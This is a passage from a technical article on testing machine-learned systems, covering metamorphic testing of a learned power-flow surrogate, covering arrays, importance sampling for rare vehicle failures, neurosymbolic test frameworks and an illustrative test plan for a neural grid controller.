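| Swap the two ends of a line | Same settings | The line doesn't adjust or shift the voltage |
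| Split a generator into two equal halves | The two outputs add up to the original | The generator's cost curve doesn't bend downwards |
| Replace a load with a free generator fixed at the opposite power | Same settings for all other equipment | The demand isn't zero |
| Add a second, unconnected grid | Same settings in the first grid | The second grid is a valid problem |

Splitting a generator in two also requires a new cost formula. If producing p megawatts costs 0.01p², producing 100 megawatts costs 100. Each half then needs the formula 0.02p², so that producing 50 megawatts costs 50 and the total stays at 100. A tester who copied the original formula would halve the total cost and get a false alarm.

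Nair and colleagues also solve sampled pairs with a conventional solver to confirm that a transformation has left the problem unchanged. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) accepts a relation only if its tolerance is larger than the measurement's unavoidable numerical error.

A violation proves that the answer depends on something that shouldn't matter, but not necessarily that either answer is wrong. A grid problem can have several equally good solutions, and the network might have found two of them. If correct solutions differ by at most D and the two predictions differ by δ, then at least one prediction is wrong by at least

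(δ − D) / 2.

If there is only one correct solution, D is zero, so a difference of 0.30 per unit means that at least one answer is wrong by 0.15 or more.

GridSFM-Open violated each of the thirteen relations on at least one of five grids. Copies with random weights failed nearly the same relations, so the faults don't come from training. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) traces some of the faults to the steps that prepare the model's inputs. One cause was an indexing bug. Another was a step that selects up to 64 buses as reference points partly by their number, so renumbering the buses changes which ones it selects.

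A graph network can have built-in symmetry, so that it treats buses identically whatever their order, but the complete system loses that property if an earlier step depends on how the buses are numbered. Peng and Nair examined 17 configurations, two of them trained models and 15 with random weights, and every one failed at least six relations. A proof about the network alone wouldn't have revealed faults in how its inputs were prepared.

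Metamorphic tests can also show how a fault grows with the size of the problem. Nair and colleagues rotated and reflected the maps of cities given to a network that plans the shortest round trip. The network's answers were inconsistent in 12.7 percent of tests with 20 cities and 89.5 percent of tests with 100.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of correctness, because a network that always gives the same answer would pass many of them. When Peng and Nair added transformed grids to the training data, the typical inconsistency fell in all four models they trained, but every prediction still broke the AC constraints. Repairs also need separate tests of accuracy and feasibility. Nair and colleagues removed some inconsistencies in GridSFM-Open without retraining it, but they did not show that any repair preserved accuracy and feasibility on every grid.

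### Choosing which combinations to test

The visibility agent failed because of an unusual combination of two conditions. Covering arrays help testers include such combinations without running every possible test. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors occurs at least once.

Suppose a drone has ten on/off options, which allow 1,024 combinations. Six tests are enough to cover every pair. In the first test, all options are off. For the other five tests, assign each option a different set of three tests in which it is on. There are C(5,3) = 10 such sets, one for each option. Now take any two options:

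- Both are off in the first test.
- Their sets are different but equally large, so each option is on in some test where the other is off.
- Two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so both options are on in at least one test.

All four combinations therefore occur. With eight tests, the same construction covers C(7,4) = 35 options, and with twenty it covers C(19,10) = 92,378. Each extra test nearly doubles the number of options covered, so the number of tests needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. Practical tools don't always find the shortest list of tests. *FairSense* (2025) gives an example with 12 tests for ten options.

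A similar argument works for larger groups and more levels. Take a grid with 20 loads, each at a low, medium or high level. There are C(20,3) × 27 = 30,780 ways to choose three loads and set their levels. A random test includes any particular one of these with probability 1/27, so N random tests miss on average

30,780 × (26/27)ᴺ

of them. This falls below 1 at N = 274, so some list of 274 tests must miss none. For 40 loads the figure is 332, so doubling the loads adds only 58 tests. Covering groups of four among 20 loads is more expensive and takes about 1,040.

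Real factors may also have forbidden combinations. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), four factors have 34 valid combinations, and nine of these cover every valid pair of values.

The case for testing only small groups of factors together comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no fault involves more than three factors, and each factor has only a few distinct levels, testing every combination of levels for each group of three factors is as good as testing every possible combination.

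There is less reason to expect failures to depend on only a few inputs in neural networks than in ordinary code. An if-statement usually depends on only a few variables, but a unit in a network's first layer can depend on every input, so a failure may require a particular combination of hundreds of pixels. Testers also have to group continuous inputs into levels, and a network can behave differently within a level. For example, if a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in fog, a single foggy image has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem.

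*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tested a learned object detector on covering arrays, sets of images that covered groups of two, three and four factors. The results did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. One likely reason is that a covering array ignores how often conditions occur. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of objects in rain and 1 percent otherwise, and it rains 10 percent of the time. Its overall error rate is 1.4 percent, but a test set with rain in half the images would give 3 percent. Covering arrays are useful for finding failures, but they can't measure how often failures will occur in use.

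The choice of factors also determines what an array guarantees. *M³-Test* (2026) considers tests for models that answer questions about images, where each test alters both the image and the question. If testers treat each altered image as a level of one factor and each altered question as a level of another, covering all pairs requires testing every combination. If they instead treat the kind of alteration and its strength as separate factors, they need fewer tests but cover less.

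Some researchers cover combinations of activity inside the network instead of combinations of inputs. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), this can take a lot of computation for large models. *M³-Test* cites evidence that covering more neurons doesn't reliably find more defects. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that covering arrays ensure variety but don't predict how a model will respond to combinations that testers left out.

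### Searching for rare failures

Random tests waste most of their time on uneventful cases. Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in simulation, then corrects for this in the result. Each simulated case gets the weight

w = (probability in real use) / (probability in the simulation).

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test then crashes 1 percent of the time. The crash rate is one in a million, so observing 100 crashes takes about 100 million ordinary encounters. If the simulator makes the front car brake hard in half of all encounters, 100 crashes take only 20,000. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimated rate is

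(100 × 0.0002) / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

This is 5,000 times faster and about as precise, but the speed-up depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million ordinary encounters because low sun blinds its camera. The true crash rate is then about two in a million. But only 10,000 of the 20,000 simulated encounters are ordinary, so there is about a 1 percent chance that they include such a crash. The test would almost certainly produce an estimate of about half the true rate, with a narrow margin of error.

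Choosing dangerous cases by hand becomes difficult when many vehicles interact over many seconds. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make dangerous manoeuvres. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning could focus on critical ones, and reported that this made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures actively.

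Finding a failure takes less information than estimating its rate. A search program can find a sequence of events that leads to a crash without data on how likely those events are, but the result shows only that a crash is possible. To estimate the rate, testers need realistic probabilities for the behaviour of other drivers, the weather and everything else they vary.

If developers train and test an informed model in the same simulator, the simulator's errors affect both. The braking agent learned to stop on simulated ice with impossible grip, and it passed its tests because they simulated the same grip. Testers can use a separately written simulator, but they also need some measurements from the real system because both simulators could contain the same wrong equation.

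### Frameworks that combine the steps

Several groups have tried to organise such methods into a complete process. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), by Jakeman and colleagues, adapts practices from conventional scientific computing into recommendations on problem definition, verification, validation and continuous credibility building. The terms are narrower in this field. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that they are the right equations. Both matter because, as the friction error shows, a program could solve the printed equations perfectly and still simulate a car moving in a way that real road friction would not allow.

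Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that present methods are only "partly sufficient" for neurosymbolic systems. They describe testing the network and the symbolic part separately, or using the symbolic part to check the network's output, as a shield does. Their example of separate testing is DeepProbLog, in which a network recognises symbols such as digits and a logic program reasons about them. Testers can look for altered images that confuse the network and can verify the logic with standard methods.

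Testing the parts separately doesn't rule out reasoning shortcuts unless testers also have labels for the individual digits. Some systems are also hard to divide into parts. Renkhoff and colleagues found no test framework suitable for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program in which a network guides a search through possible moves. They call for frameworks designed for neurosymbolic systems and mention a few early ones for specific applications.

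KI Wissen, a German research project involving universities and companies, worked on adding knowledge to self-driving cars and checking whether the cars follow it. Its three use cases were detecting partly hidden pedestrians, complex lane changes and controlled exceptions to traffic rules. The project's methods turn traffic rules into formal diagrams, then use the diagrams to generate monitors that check whether a car follows the rules as it drives in simulation.

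The use case about exceptions shows why conformity alone is a poor test of good driving. A car that never crosses a solid line obeys the rule but may get stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Grundt and colleagues, whose relevance test grew out of this project, report that participants had little guidance on which knowledge to add or how to add it. They cite interviews in which ten developers of safety-critical systems described a similar lack of guidance on selecting training data.

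None of these frameworks specifies how many tests are enough. That depends on the system, the failure rate its users can accept and the cost of each test.

### A test plan for the grid controller

Suppose a grid has 20 loads, 10 generators and 40 lines, and each load varies between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. A neural network sets the generators every five minutes. Its developers trained it with a penalty for breaking voltage and line limits, and an output stage caps each generator's power. A conventional solver calculates the resulting voltages and flows in about 10 milliseconds. The following test plan is illustrative and is not an industry standard.

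| Property | Method | Number of tests | When to stop and investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations and limits are correct | Compare the code with an independent solver and measurements, and each limit with equipment records | 1,000 demand patterns and every limit | Any difference above the agreed tolerance |
| The penalty improves behaviour | Train five networks with it and five without, then compare their violations | The same 10,000 patterns for all ten | No clear improvement |
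| Generators stay within their power limits | Prove it from the code of the output stage, then test just inside and outside each limit | 40 | Any violation |
| Equivalent descriptions of the grid give the same answer | Metamorphic testing with five relations | 1,000 pairs | Any valid pair above the numerical threshold |
| Voltages and lines stay within limits at unusual demands | Test every combination of minimum and maximum loads, then a covering array with a middle level | 1,048,576 and 274 | Any violation |
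| Voltages and lines stay within limits in expected use | Draw random patterns from a model of future demand | 3 million | Any violation |
| The system switches to a conventional solver after a line failure | Remove each line in turn | 4,000 (100 patterns per line) | Any missed switch |
| The system works on the real grid | Run it for six months without letting it control anything | About 52,000 decisions | Any violation or unexplained difference from the measured grid |

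The team should train the network without the penalty on the same data, at the same size and for the same time as the network with it. If the penalty makes no difference, the team can drop it and no longer has to tune its weight. For the other properties, the team can judge voltages and flows without knowing the cheapest settings, because the conventional solver shows whether each pattern breaks a limit.

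With 20 loads, the team can test every combination of minimum and maximum loads, because the 2²⁰ cases take only about three hours. These combinations are worth testing because the worst violations in earlier grid networks occurred at the edges of the demand range. With 40 loads, the same test would take about 350 years, so the team would have to search for combinations that cause violations instead.

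The 3 million random patterns take a little over eight hours. If none breaks a limit, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one pattern in a million does. The controller makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so this bound corresponds to roughly one violation every nine and a half years. The six-month trial gives a much weaker bound of about one in 17,000, even if its decisions are independent, but it uses real demand and real sensors. The two results support different claims, so the team shouldn't combine them into a single failure rate.

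The plan contains no proof for voltages and lines, because bound propagation can't continue through the conventional solver, and the bounds for a network that predicts all voltages might be too loose to use.

After a violation, the team should find the cause before retraining. If they change any weights, they have to repeat every test of the network's behaviour and draw new random patterns. They can keep the old failures as extra tests, but a network trained on those patterns may pass them without having improved elsewhere. The checks of the equations and equipment limits remain valid unless the equations or limits also change.

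A purely learned controller would need almost the same plan. Only the comparison with and without the penalty would be unnecessary. Testers would still have to check the equations and limits, because they would use them to judge the controller's answers. The team could also add the output stage to a purely learned network, and the proof that it respects the generator limits would be just as short.

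The plan leaves many conditions untested. The covering array includes every combination of its chosen levels for any three loads, but not every combination for larger groups, and demand can fall between those levels. The plan tests the failure of one line at a time, so it doesn't cover two lines failing together, or a line failing while a demand meter gives false readings. Because it checks each decision separately, it doesn't show whether a generator can move from one setting to the next in five minutes. The solver calculates a steady state, so the tests also don't show what happens in the seconds after a setting changes. If the grid or its demand changes after the trial, the team has to test the controller again.
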